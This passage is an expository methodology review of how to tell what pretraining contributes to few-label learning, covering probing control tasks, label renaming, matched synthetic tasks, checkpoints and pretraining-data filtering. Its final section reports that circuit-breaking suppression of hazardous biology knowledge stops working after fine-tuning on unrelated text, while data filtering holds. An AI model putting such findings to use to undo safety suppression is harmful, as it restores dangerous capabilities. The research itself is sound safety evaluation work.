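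This finding is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's comparison between networks, which relies on words being easier to memorize from some representations than from others. But it means control accuracy can't be treated as a fixed property of the classifier. Selectivity is real-task accuracy minus control accuracy, so if pretraining improves memorizing, a pretrained model can have lower selectivity than its real-task accuracy would suggest. Experimenters should therefore run both the real task and the control task on both networks and report all four scores.

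### With few labels, memorizing barely pays

The memorizer's formula shows what happens to selectivity in few-label experiments. Suppose a text has 1,000 distinct words, all equally frequent, and the experimenter labels *n* words drawn at random. The chance that a given word is among them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^n$$

With 100 labels, this is about 9.5%. On a control task with two equally common labels, a perfect memorizer gets those words right and half of the rest, so it scores about 55%. This table's last column gives the selectivity of a model that scores 90% on the real task and memorizes perfectly on the control task.

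| Labels | Words seen in training | Memorizer's accuracy | Selectivity at 90% real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2% | 51.6% | 38 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 35 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 81.6% | 8 points |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.7% | −10 points |

With few labels, selectivity is therefore large for any model that generalizes, regardless of why it does. If the real task is to say whether a word ends in "s", a network that reads letters might start from random weights, learn the rule within 100 labels and score 90%. If the task is instead to tell nouns from verbs, a pretrained model that already distinguishes them might also score 90% after 100 labels. Both have a selectivity of at least 35 points, but only the second model has it because of pretraining. As with shuffled labels, the baseline doesn't depend on how hard the real task is, so the task-difficulty confound remains.

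Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity on part-of-speech tagging rose when they cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400. They suggest that the real task needs fewer examples than the control task. This is surely right, but it would also be true of almost any task whose labels follow a rule.

The effect is smaller in real text because a few words are very common. Suppose the second most common of the 1,000 words appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as in real text. A sample of 100 labels then covers about half of the words in new text, and the memorizer scores about 75%. The same model's selectivity falls from 35 points to 15, although the model and the real task are unchanged. Comparing selectivity across datasets at a given number of labels therefore requires knowing the share of test words that appeared in training.

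Prequential codelength also reflects how slowly a model memorizes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a classifier trained on ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, got 96.3% of control tags and 93.7% of real tags right, so selectivity was negative. But encoding the control tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. On the first LSTM layer, the control tags took 515,000 bits and the real tags 96,000. The classifier learned the real tags from far fewer labels, which its accuracy after training on the full dataset did not show.

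Codelength doesn't solve the problem of difficulty either. In the example with 1,000 equally common words, a learner that starts with equal probabilities for each label uses one bit to encode the label of each new word and none for repeats. The first 100 control labels therefore take about 95 bits, whatever the real task is.

A control task adds nothing if no item occurs twice. Whole film reviews rarely repeat, so giving each review its own random label amounts to shuffling labels between examples. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a control of this kind stayed near chance. One model's accuracy rose by 26.71 points through its first layer and its selectivity rose by 26.70, so subtracting the control's accuracy made almost no difference.

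Experimenters can rule out memorized word labels more simply by keeping the training and test words separate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this and leaves out control tasks for that reason. Adding a control task to such a split can make selectivity higher than the score on the real task. This happened when Wang and colleagues split short word sequences this way to predict how common the sequences are. The control classifier did worse than a constant guess, so its score was negative, and subtracting it raised selectivity.

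### Renaming the answers

Another kind of control keeps the real task and changes only the names of the answers. An experimenter might replace "positive" with "foo" and "negative" with "bar" throughout the training and test sets. The reviews still fall into the same two groups, but the model can no longer use what it knows about the words "positive" and "negative".

Unlike selectivity, this comparison controls for task difficulty. A network with random weights has no prior associations with "positive" or "foo", so renaming the answers shouldn't change its expected learning curve if scoring considers only the permitted answers. If a pretrained model learns more slowly with the new names, the difference must come from pretraining. However, the comparison measures only the benefit of already connecting the answer words with the right inputs. A model that still learns quickly with "foo" and "bar"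 may have learned the distinction during pretraining, or the distinction may be easy to learn.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this benefit in labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model with 355 million weights, in three ways. In the first, the model filled a blank in a written prompt with a meaningful word such as "yes" or "no". The second used the same prompt but replaced the answer words with random first names, which they call a null verbalizer. The third used no prompt, and a new classification layer gave the answer. They then calculated how many more examples one method needed than another to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the range of accuracies that both reached.

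| Examples saved, on average | Prompt instead of new layer | Meaningful answers instead of names | Prompt with names instead of new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| RTE | 282 | 404 | −122 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 299 | 453 |
| MNLI | 3,506 | 150 | 3,355 |

CB, RTE and MNLI all test whether one passage follows from another. On CB, the smallest dataset, the meaning of the answer words accounted for most of the prompt's benefit. On RTE it accounted for all of the benefit, since the prompt with names did worse than a new layer. On MNLI the answer words saved 150 examples, with a standard deviation of 252, so the average effect could be zero. Le Scao and Rush suggest that the model adapts to the names as labels accumulate. An average over thousands of labels can therefore hide a large benefit at 32 labels. Each curve also shows the best result from four runs, which somewhat inflates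 the results for all three methods.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) renamed the answers in few-shot prompts for seven classification tasks, usually with 16 examples per class. Switching to "foo" and "bar" lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance with the new names, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

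The large model's success shows that it could work out from the examples which name went with which class. The small models' failures are harder to interpret. A small model may be unable to tell the classes apart, or it may tell them apart but be unable to learn their new names from a prompt. Fine-tuning on the renamed answers would help separate these cases, since it gives the model another way to learn the names.

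Reversing the labels is a harder version of the same control, because the model has to act against the usual meaning of the words. When Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the prompt, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% measured against the true labels, so the model was mostly following the reversed examples. Many models adapt less completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as the experiment allowed.

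Later training can also change the result. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with fully reversed labels, but versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", instruction training raised the smallest model's accuracy by 9.6 points. Resistance to reversed labels therefore depends on how strongly a model relies on the usual meanings of words, as well as on what it has already learned about the task.

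### Shuffling within groups

The fixed labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for one shortcut, memorizing words. Experimenters can adapt the idea to any surface feature that might predict the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for position in a text. They had two language models solve 9,120 problems step by step, and recorded the models' internal state at each word of the reasoning. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't, and trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the state.

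States from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones. A classifier could therefore do better than chance just by detecting how far along a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to measure this. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang do with words. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so every position keeps its exact success rate.

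| AUC, average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Chance is 0.5. The last row estimates how well position alone predicts the real labels, which is hardly at all. The middle row shows how well the classifier can memorize arbitrary labels for positions. This is less relevant because the real success rates aren't arbitrary. With the real labels, the classifier beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks in both models. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about cause and effect, where the classifier scored only 0.524.

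The shuffle controls only for the feature that defines the groups. The states at a given position come from different problems, so shuffling labels among them also breaks the link between each label and its problem. If some problems are easier than others and the model's internal state reflects this, the classifier could beat the control by recognizing easy problems. Testing for this would require shuffling labels within each problem.

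The same method suits few-label experiments. Suppose 32 film reviews include 16 with an exclamation mark, of which 12 are positive, and 16 without, of which 4 are positive. Shuffling the labels within each group of 16 preserves these proportions. A model that learns to use only the exclamation mark will score 75% on new reviews with the same proportions. If the pretrained model scores 90% with the real labels, 15 points depend on something other than the exclamation mark. An ordinary shuffle has a baseline of 50%, so the difference would have been 40 points.

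Small groups weaken this control. In the example, 62.5% of the labels are still correct after an average shuffle, so a model that can already judge sentiment may infer the task from them and score above 75%. Finer groups make the problem worse. If the experimenter groups 32 reviews by film and most films have only one review, most labels can't move, and the shuffled training set is nearly the same as the real one.

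## Can a synthetic task be matched in difficulty?

A matched synthetic task is meant to be absent from pretraining and as hard as the real task for a learner without relevant prior knowledge. An experimenter trains the same pretrained model on both tasks and compares the learning curves. If the match is good and the model needs far fewer labels for the real task, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so prior knowledge is the likely reason.

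This comparison could separate two effects that a comparison with random weights alone combines. In the earlier invented example, the network with random weights needed 8,000 labels for sentiment and the pretrained model needed 32, a ratio of 250. Suppose that on a synthetic task they need 8,000 and 1,000, a ratio of 8. Then pretraining reduces the labels needed by a factor of 8 even on an unfamiliar task, and the remaining factor of about 31 comes from something that helps with sentiment in particular.

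The control comparison depends on matching the two tasks in difficulty. An experimenter can do this for one chosen learner, sometimes exactly, but the same tasks may be far from matched for another learner.

### Four ways to match

| What the experimenter matches | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, number of classes and their balance | The same film reviews, relabelled by an invented rule that splits them evenly | How hard the rule is to find |
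| The rule, under unfamiliar symbols | Addition with the ten digits swapped around | The effect of the symbols' old meanings on a pretrained model |
| The length of the rule, written as a program | The same arithmetic in another number base | How easily a network finds the rule |
| The from-scratch learning curve | An invented rule, adjusted until a random-weight network needs as many labels as it does for the real task | Difficulty for any other learner |

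Input length and program length can fail badly as measures of difficulty, as an experiment with arithmetic shows. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained transformers from random weights on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. The network reads the digits of a number up to 200,000 and writes the digits of the result. This table gives the number of training examples it needed for 90% accuracy on new numbers, averaged over two runs.

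| Number base | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 410 |
| 12 | 5 | 1,700 |
| 24 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 5 | 5,500 |
| 8 | 6 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 18 | 7,300 |

Bases 12 and 16 have equally long inputs, but base 16 took three times as many examples. The program is also the same length in every base, because only the value of the base changes, yet the number of examples needed varies by a factor of 18. These results suggest that matching the length of the shortest program wouldn't be enough, even if anyone could compute that length.

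The difference comes from carrying. To compute 3*n* + 1, the network multiplies each digit by three, adds the carry from the digit to its right and passes a new carry to the left. In base 6, three times a digit is either a multiple of six or three more than a multiple of six. Adding a carry of at most two never reaches the next multiple of six, so the outgoing carry depends only on the digit itself. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, and an incoming carry of one changes the outgoing carry from one to two. A run of such digits lets the last digit of the input affect the first digit of the output. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that the bases divisible by three would be easier. For a second map, with 5*n* + 1, the easy bases were those divisible by five, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16.

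### An exact match for one learner

Changing a task's symbols can produce a synthetic task that is exactly as hard for a network with random weights. Such a network starts with an independent random vector for each token, all drawn from the same distribution. Swapping tokens one for one throughout the training and test sets only changes which token gets which vector, so the network's expected learning curve stays the same. For example, an experimenter could replace each digit from 1 to 8 with the next one up, replace 9 with 1, and leave 0 alone, so that 22 × 3 = 66 becomes 33 × 4 = 77. This arithmetic is exactly as hard for the network to learn as ordinary arithmetic, provided that the swap turns single tokens into single tokens.

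A pretrained network has seen digits, however, and their old meanings can interfere with learning new ones. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 13% on a task that combined strings of bits using remapped symbols. Fine-tuning on data with the same remapping raised this to 60%, while people scored 97%. The paper suggests that the model tended to memorize the specific mapping. Its slow progress may therefore reflect the difficulty of overriding familiar symbols, which a random-weight network doesn't face.

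An experimenter can measure how much the choice of symbols matters by keeping the problems fixed and varying only the symbols. *Semantic Deception* (2025) does this with prompts that each contain one of the same five additions, written in invented symbols, and a dictionary for translating the symbols. The study tests whether the additions are harder when the symbols have more meaning of their own.

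Swapping every word in a set of film reviews would also match the difficulty exactly for a random-weight network. But the pretrained model could then use neither its knowledge of English nor its knowledge of sentiment, so the comparison would no longer separate the two. The more thoroughly an experimenter disguises a task, the more kinds of prior knowledge the gap reflects.

### Matching the from-scratch curve

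If the synthetic task has a different rule, the best approach is to measure its difficulty with a reference learner and adjust it:

1. Train the reference learner from random weights on the real task, doubling the number of labels until it reaches the chosen accuracy.
2. Do the same for several versions of a synthetic task whose difficulty can be varied, for example by changing the number base.
3. Choose the version that needs the same number of labels, or interpolate between the two nearest.
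4. Train the pretrained model on the real task and on the chosen version.

If the network from the Collatz experiments needed about 6,200 labels to reach 90% accuracy on some real task, the base-8 version would match that task at 90%. The two curves could still differ at other accuracies, because a network might stay near zero on the arithmetic for thousands of examples and then improve quickly, but improve gradually on sentiment. Matching the curves at several accuracies is therefore better. If annotators disagree about some of the real labels, the experimenter can also add random errors to the synthetic ones so that both tasks have the same upper limit on accuracy.

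This method needs as much real labelled data as the from-scratch baseline, and any fault in that baseline affects it too. If a poor learning rate made the random-weight network train badly on sentiment, the experimenter will choose a synthetic task that is too hard and overestimate how much the pretrained model learned about sentiment in pretraining.

### Labels from a random network can be easy

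Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) found in *Task Discovery* that a labelling rule taken from an untrained network can be about as learnable as a human one, so a rule with a random origin is not necessarily hard to learn. They passed the small photographs of CIFAR-10 through a randomly initialized image network, ResNet-18, ranked the images by the network's output, and labelled the upper half 1 and the lower half 0.

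They then trained two new networks on the same labels from different starting weights and measured how often the two agreed on new images. This agreement score is about 0.5 when each image gets an independent random label, because the labels contain no pattern for both networks to learn. It was about 0.85 for labels from a random network, similar to the score for tasks that divide the ten human-labelled classes into two groups of five.

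The random network's labels are easier because they are computed from the image by the kind of function the architecture favours. Different random networks also tend to produce similar tasks. Labels from two of them matched on 68% of images on average. The minimum possible was 50%, because one network's labels were flipped whenever that improved the match. Drawing more random networks therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

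Agreement between trained networks only partly measures a task's difficulty. If networks trained on a task average 90% accuracy, two of them must agree on at least 80% of test images, since 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because networks can agree on the wrong answer. Agreement also becomes misleading when training data is scarce, because it then rises for random labels, as Atanov and colleagues found, possibly because the networks stay close to their starting weights. For few-label work, experimenters should instead count the labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

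People are poor judges of which synthetic tasks are hard for a network. In one of Atanov and colleagues' examples, an image's label depends on whether the green value of a single pixel is above a threshold. The labels would look random to a person, but a network learned the rule and labeled 96% of new images correctly. An experimenter who chose this task because it looks hard would probably find that the pretrained model learns it quickly, and might wrongly conclude that the model's speed on the real task was unremarkable.

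### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Researchers have often compared a familiar task with an altered version of it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents 11 such comparisons. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10. Others moved the starting positions of chess pieces or changed the tuning of a guitar. GPT-4 got over 95% of the sums right in base 10 and under 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*.

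Wu and colleagues also checked whether a model had understood the unfamiliar base by asking it which number comes after a given one. They then included up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. This is the closest the study comes to a pair of few-label learning curves. The gap narrowed but remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off by 16 examples.

Wu and colleagues wanted the two versions to be equally hard, but concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average, but by the carry argument, addition should be about equally hard in all three bases. An incoming carry affects the outgoing one only when the two digits add up to one less than the base, which happens for 11% of digit pairs in base 9, 10% in base 10 and 9% in base 11. Such small differences are unlikely to explain a drop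 from 95% to 20%. Training a network from scratch in each base would test this directly.

The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This is stronger evidence of prior knowledge than the comparison with base 10 alone, because difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if the more common bases also happened to be easier.

An altered task can also be harder for a pretrained model than for one trained from scratch. A pretrained model might add base-9 numbers by converting them to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about melodies, where a model asked for a note in an unfamiliar key might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it. These extra steps come from what the model learned in pretraining, so they wouldn't affect the learning curve of a model trained from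 scratch.

In other cases the old skill makes the new task easier. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses off-by-one addition, where 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6. The rule is new, but a model that learned addition in pretraining only has to learn to add one to the sum. If a pretrained model learned ordinary and off-by-one addition equally fast, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had no special knowledge of addition.

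### Fine-tuning on the altered rule

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic with swapped digits or redefined operations, for example making *a* + *b* mean *a* + *b* + 3. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of swapped digits, models of 3 to 8 billion weights exceeded 90% accuracy on new sums. They also generally scored above 80% on word problems under the altered rule, although the fine-tuning data contained none.

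Chen and colleagues argue that a rule that contradicts ordinary arithmetic can't have been in the pretraining data. Such a rule is a better guarantee of novelty than unusual inputs, or than the newly generated arithmetic used to test random rewards, which keeps the ordinary rules. But the success on word problems shows that pretraining helped with the altered task, because the models must already have been able to turn a story about potatoes and dishes into a calculation.

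The altered sums alone would have been weaker evidence of this. When Chen and colleagues froze most of the later layers of a Phi-3 model, it still learned the sums, but its accuracy on word problems fell as much as 80 points behind. A model can therefore fit an altered rule without connecting it to the skills it already has. The result also covers only one point on a learning curve, 3,000 examples, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough or how many a random-weight network would need.

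*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) provides a well-controlled way to run such pairs. Its toolkit tests a model on 81 additions, then fine-tunes it on either correct or fabricated sums with identical settings. Identical settings don't make the two tasks equally hard, because a network can generalize from correct sums but can only memorize fabricated ones if they follow no rule.

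Pretraining can change how fast a model learns an artificial task. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a normally pretrained model with 300 million weights learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers during fine-tuning much faster than a model with perturbed pretraining. Other features of learning may stay the same. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, which couldn't add four numbers before fine-tuning, learned the leading digits of the answer first, as models without pretraining did. Both studies track accuracy during training. A matched comparison would instead vary the number of labels and train each model until it stopped improving.

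### New labels for known facts

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built synthetic tasks from facts that a model may already know. For example, they took pairs of places and continents and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", Paris is paired with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places without mentioning continents, then tested it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should answer "crab" for Munich only if it has grouped the two cities together.

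The experiment covered 70 relations, such as the headquarters of companies and the populations of towns, and eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Each relation had at least five possible answers and 25 fine-tuning subjects (the places, companies or other items that the facts describe). The prompts presented the new facts as details from a novel, so the models didn't have to learn anything false about the world. The models trained on four wordings of each fact and were tested on a fifth. All eleven learned the labels of their fine-tuning subjects perfectly, so the differences were in how well they did on new subjects.

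Mehri and Schütze wanted to know which relations would generalize. Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal activity at the subject's name. They scored the probe on held-out subjects and subtracted the score for always giving the most common answer. They then correlated the result with accuracy on the new labels across the 70 relations, separately for each model.

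| Correlation with accuracy on new subjects | Range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, no controls | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear probe, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear probe, all four controls together | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall, no controls | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for the linear probe | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy at choosing the original answer when asked directly. The other three controls are the number of possible answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large collection of pretraining text. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts or locations, hardly affected the result, with the uncontrolled correlation staying between 0.91 and 0.93 in the model tested. Changing the random assignment of labels and the fine-tuning seed also made little difference.

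For each relation, the new task keeps the original's subjects, groups and group sizes. Only the group names change, as when "foo" and "bar" replace "positive" and "negative", so both versions should be equally hard for a random-weight network.

The design also guards against tasks that are easy to learn from the labels alone. The word "Munich" contains no clue to the city's continent, so a learner that knows nothing about cities should stay near chance on new ones, however many others it has trained on. If a pretrained model does well, most of its success must come from pretraining. Some names do contain clues, such as a company called British Railways Board or a town whose spelling suggests a language. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about spelling for this reason, but they didn't run a random-weight network to measure the remaining clues. The approach also works only for tasks whose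 answers depend on facts that aren't in the input, which excludes sentiment and arithmetic.

Comparisons between relations are less well controlled. The relations differ in how many answers and subjects they have, and the statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The study also has no curve over label counts, so it can't show how many labels each relation needs.

The high correlation is partly expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learn the same groups from the same subjects. Anything that makes the groups easy to tell apart, including clues in the names, will raise both scores. Training the same probe on a random-weight copy of each model would show how much of the correlation comes from such clues.

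The difficulty of a relation can't explain the pattern in the models' mistakes. Mehri and Schütze translated each of 37,571 wrong labels back into the original answer it stood for, so "zebra" for Munich became Asia. They then divided the credit for each error among the explanations that predicted it. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among subjects. The pretrained model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. A hard relation would produce more mistakes, but it wouldn't make them match the probe's answers for particular subjects. The match suggests that fine-tuning built on groupings the model already had, although most of the errors remain unexplained.

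The recall results show that a model can know a set of facts and still fail to generalize new labels that depend on them. So if a pretrained model learns a real task no faster than its synthetic match, it may still have the relevant knowledge, but in a form that fine-tuning doesn't easily use.

### Matched for which learner?

The main objection to synthetic matching is that two tasks can be equally hard for one learner but very different in difficulty for another. An invented example compares sentiment with two synthetic tasks. In the order task, the label depends on which of two made-up words comes first in a text. In the counting task, the label depends on whether a text contains more words from one made-up list than from another.

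| Labels needed for 90% accuracy (invented) | Sentiment | Order task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 32 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Same network from random weights | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 20,000 | never | 20,000 |

Both synthetic tasks match sentiment in difficulty when judged by the random-weight network. The pretrained model needed 125 times fewer labels to learn sentiment than to learn the order task, but only 31 times fewer than to learn the counting task. The word counter shows that the order task was a poor match, because that task requires information about order that isn't needed to reach 90% on sentiment.

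Atanov and colleagues found that the agreement scores of ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network had a correlation of 0.8 across human-labelled tasks, so the same tasks seemed to be easy for both. The correlation fell to 0.17 when the comparison included tasks designed to have high agreement for ResNet-18, which suggests that tasks matched in difficulty for one network may not be matched for another. Measuring difficulty in bits doesn't avoid this problem, because prequential codelength also depends on the learning algorithm, as the formula in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows.

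Earlier training can also change a task's difficulty without any change in architecture. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, from a network that had already learned the base-8 Collatz task, froze it, and trained a new output half on 1,000 numbers. It reached 96% accuracy on new numbers, compared with 27% for an output half trained on a frozen random encoder. With 50,000 numbers, the two ended up equally accurate, so the features from earlier training had reduced the number of labels needed. Donoway and colleagues report a similar effect using excess description length. They find that pretraining on related tasks can change the pattern for a new task from the one they associate with teaching to the one they associate with elicitation.

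Pretraining can bias the comparison in either direction, even when the from-scratch curves match perfectly. If the counting task used real words with misleading meanings, the pretrained model might need 5,000 labels for it instead of 1,000, and its advantage on sentiment would appear to be 156-fold. If the task reused a skill from pretraining, the model might need only 40 labels, and the advantage would almost disappear, even though the model's knowledge of sentiment would be the same in both cases.

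### Using a family of tasks

The best approach is to use many synthetic tasks and several reference learners, because no single task is a neutral standard. An experimenter might build 19 tasks with different kinds of rules, such as counting, order and arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. The reference learners could be the pretrained model's network trained from random weights, a smaller network and a model that uses only word counts. The experimenter would keep only the tasks that are no harder than the real one for any of these learners, then compare how many labels the pretrained model needs across the whole set.

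If the model learns the real task from fewer labels than it needs for any of the 19 synthetic ones, the advantage is unlikely to be accidental, because a task drawn from the same family would come first out of 20 only 5% of the time. This assumes that the real task is otherwise like the synthetic ones, which is hard to defend if the real task is in ordinary English and the synthetic ones use made-up symbols. Including synthetic tasks in ordinary English would help, because the model could use its general knowledge of English on those too.

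The family should also include tasks that vary in familiarity. If tasks are equally hard to learn from scratch, but the pretrained model needs fewer labels for those that resemble more common pretraining material, prior knowledge is a better explanation than a bad difficulty match. Wu and colleagues' results for common and uncommon number bases follow this pattern, though they used prompts instead of fine-tuning and had no from-scratch curves. The experimenter should choose the tasks and predict their order before training the pretrained model, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did for the number bases. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily keep only the synthetic tasks that make the real one look exceptional.

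A family of tasks can rule out the learners that seem most plausible, though not every learner that might find the real task easy. The spread across the tasks gives a range for the pretrained model's advantage. In the invented example, sentiment took 31 to 125 times fewer labels than the two synthetic tasks, but only the lower figure holds up after the word counter has ruled out the order task.

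## Which part of pretraining produced the gain?

A network with random weights lacks everything that pretraining provides, so comparing a pretrained model with it can't isolate what the model learned about one task. In sentiment classification, for example, the random network has to learn English from the labeled examples before it can learn to recognize praise. A closer control would have learned English but not sentiment. Experimenters can approximate this by changing one part of pretraining and keeping the rest, such as by stopping early or leaving out the relevant text.

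In the earlier invented example, the label ratio for sentiment was 250 (8,000 labels against 32). Suppose a third model, pretrained on the same text with all the opinions removed, needs 800 labels. Then the other text reduced the number of labels needed tenfold, from 8,000 to 800, and the opinions reduced it a further 25-fold, from 800 to 32. These factors depend on the order in which we add the parts. Opinions might save far fewer labels for a model pretrained on nothing else.

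### Checkpoints taken during pretraining

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during pretraining. An experimenter can fine-tune each checkpoint on different numbers of labels and plot how many labels it needs against the amount of text it was pretrained on. The plot is much more useful with a second task for comparison. These invented numbers use the counting task from the previous section, which is as hard as sentiment for the random network.

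| Labels needed for 90% accuracy, by tokens read (invented) | 0 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 60 | 32 |
| Counting task | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Up to 10 billion tokens, performance on the two tasks improves together, so the gain looks general. Between 10 and 100 billion, the number of labels needed falls 25-fold for sentiment but only by a quarter for counting, so the model must have learned something in that stretch that helps with sentiment in particular. The sentiment row alone couldn't show whether the gain was general or specific to sentiment.

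Yao and colleagues used a similar design in their weak-to-strong experiments on Pythia and OLMo snapshots, but they compared accuracy between snapshots and did not measure how many labels each one needed.

The timing of a drop in the number of labels needed is weak evidence about its cause. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, each pretrained from ten random starts. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task relied on. An attention pattern determines which earlier words the model uses when processing a given word. A sharp drop just after a batch of film reviews could therefore be a coincidence. Averaging over several starts would show whether the drop tends to come at that point, but it would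 also make sharp drops look gradual.

Checkpoints also differ in more than their training text. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They also reset the learning rate for the second stage. If a checkpoint from after the switch needed fewer labels than one from before it, either the new data mix or the learning rate reset could be responsible.

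Branching avoids this problem. The experimenter continues pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule, but in one branch replaces the relevant text with other text. Both branches share all the text used before the checkpoint, so the comparison measures only what the later text added.

### Leaving out the relevant text

Jain and colleagues ran an early version of this control in 2023. They fine-tuned small models to drop a feature learned in pretraining, fine-tuned them again to restore it, and compared them with a control model that had never seen the feature. The dropped feature returned after little training. Without the control model, this quick return could have meant only that the feature was easy to learn. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place.

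O'Brien and colleagues applied the idea to models with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they tested this with questions about harmless facts from the same fields. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

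The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 training steps. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that their scores could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. This training used plain text, not labelled questions, so it doesn't give a label ratio, but it does show that the missing knowledge took a lot of training to replace.

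O'Brien and colleagues' comparison with suppressed knowledge is more informative about elicitation. They also took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which trains a network to scramble its internal activity on chosen topics. When they fine-tuned this model on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the suppression rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text must already have been in the model, however hard the questions are, so this test avoids the task-difficulty confound. It also needs no labels from the task.

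Few-shot prompting would have led to the wrong conclusion here. With 16 worked questions in the prompt, the circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones, although only the circuit-broken models had been trained on the relevant text.

The main weakness of filtering is that it also removes related knowledge. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the filters removed significant amounts of harmless text. In the second stage of pretraining, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Rechecking the flagged documents with a classifier reduced this to 5.0%, so the classifier judged nearly half of them acceptable. A filtered model might therefore learn slowly because it lacks knowledge of related biology.

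Two of the team's results reduce this worry. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They also answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still read biology text. A more direct check would be to run a placebo filter that removes the same number of documents on another branch of biology, and see whether the number of labels needed rises as much.

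Shortcuts in the test can also make a filtered model seem to learn quickly. On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, almost as high as the unfiltered model, which was at around 50% when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it. So they dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. In a few-label experiment without such precautions, a filtered model could gain 20 points from a handful of labels by learning a shortcut, without learning any biology.

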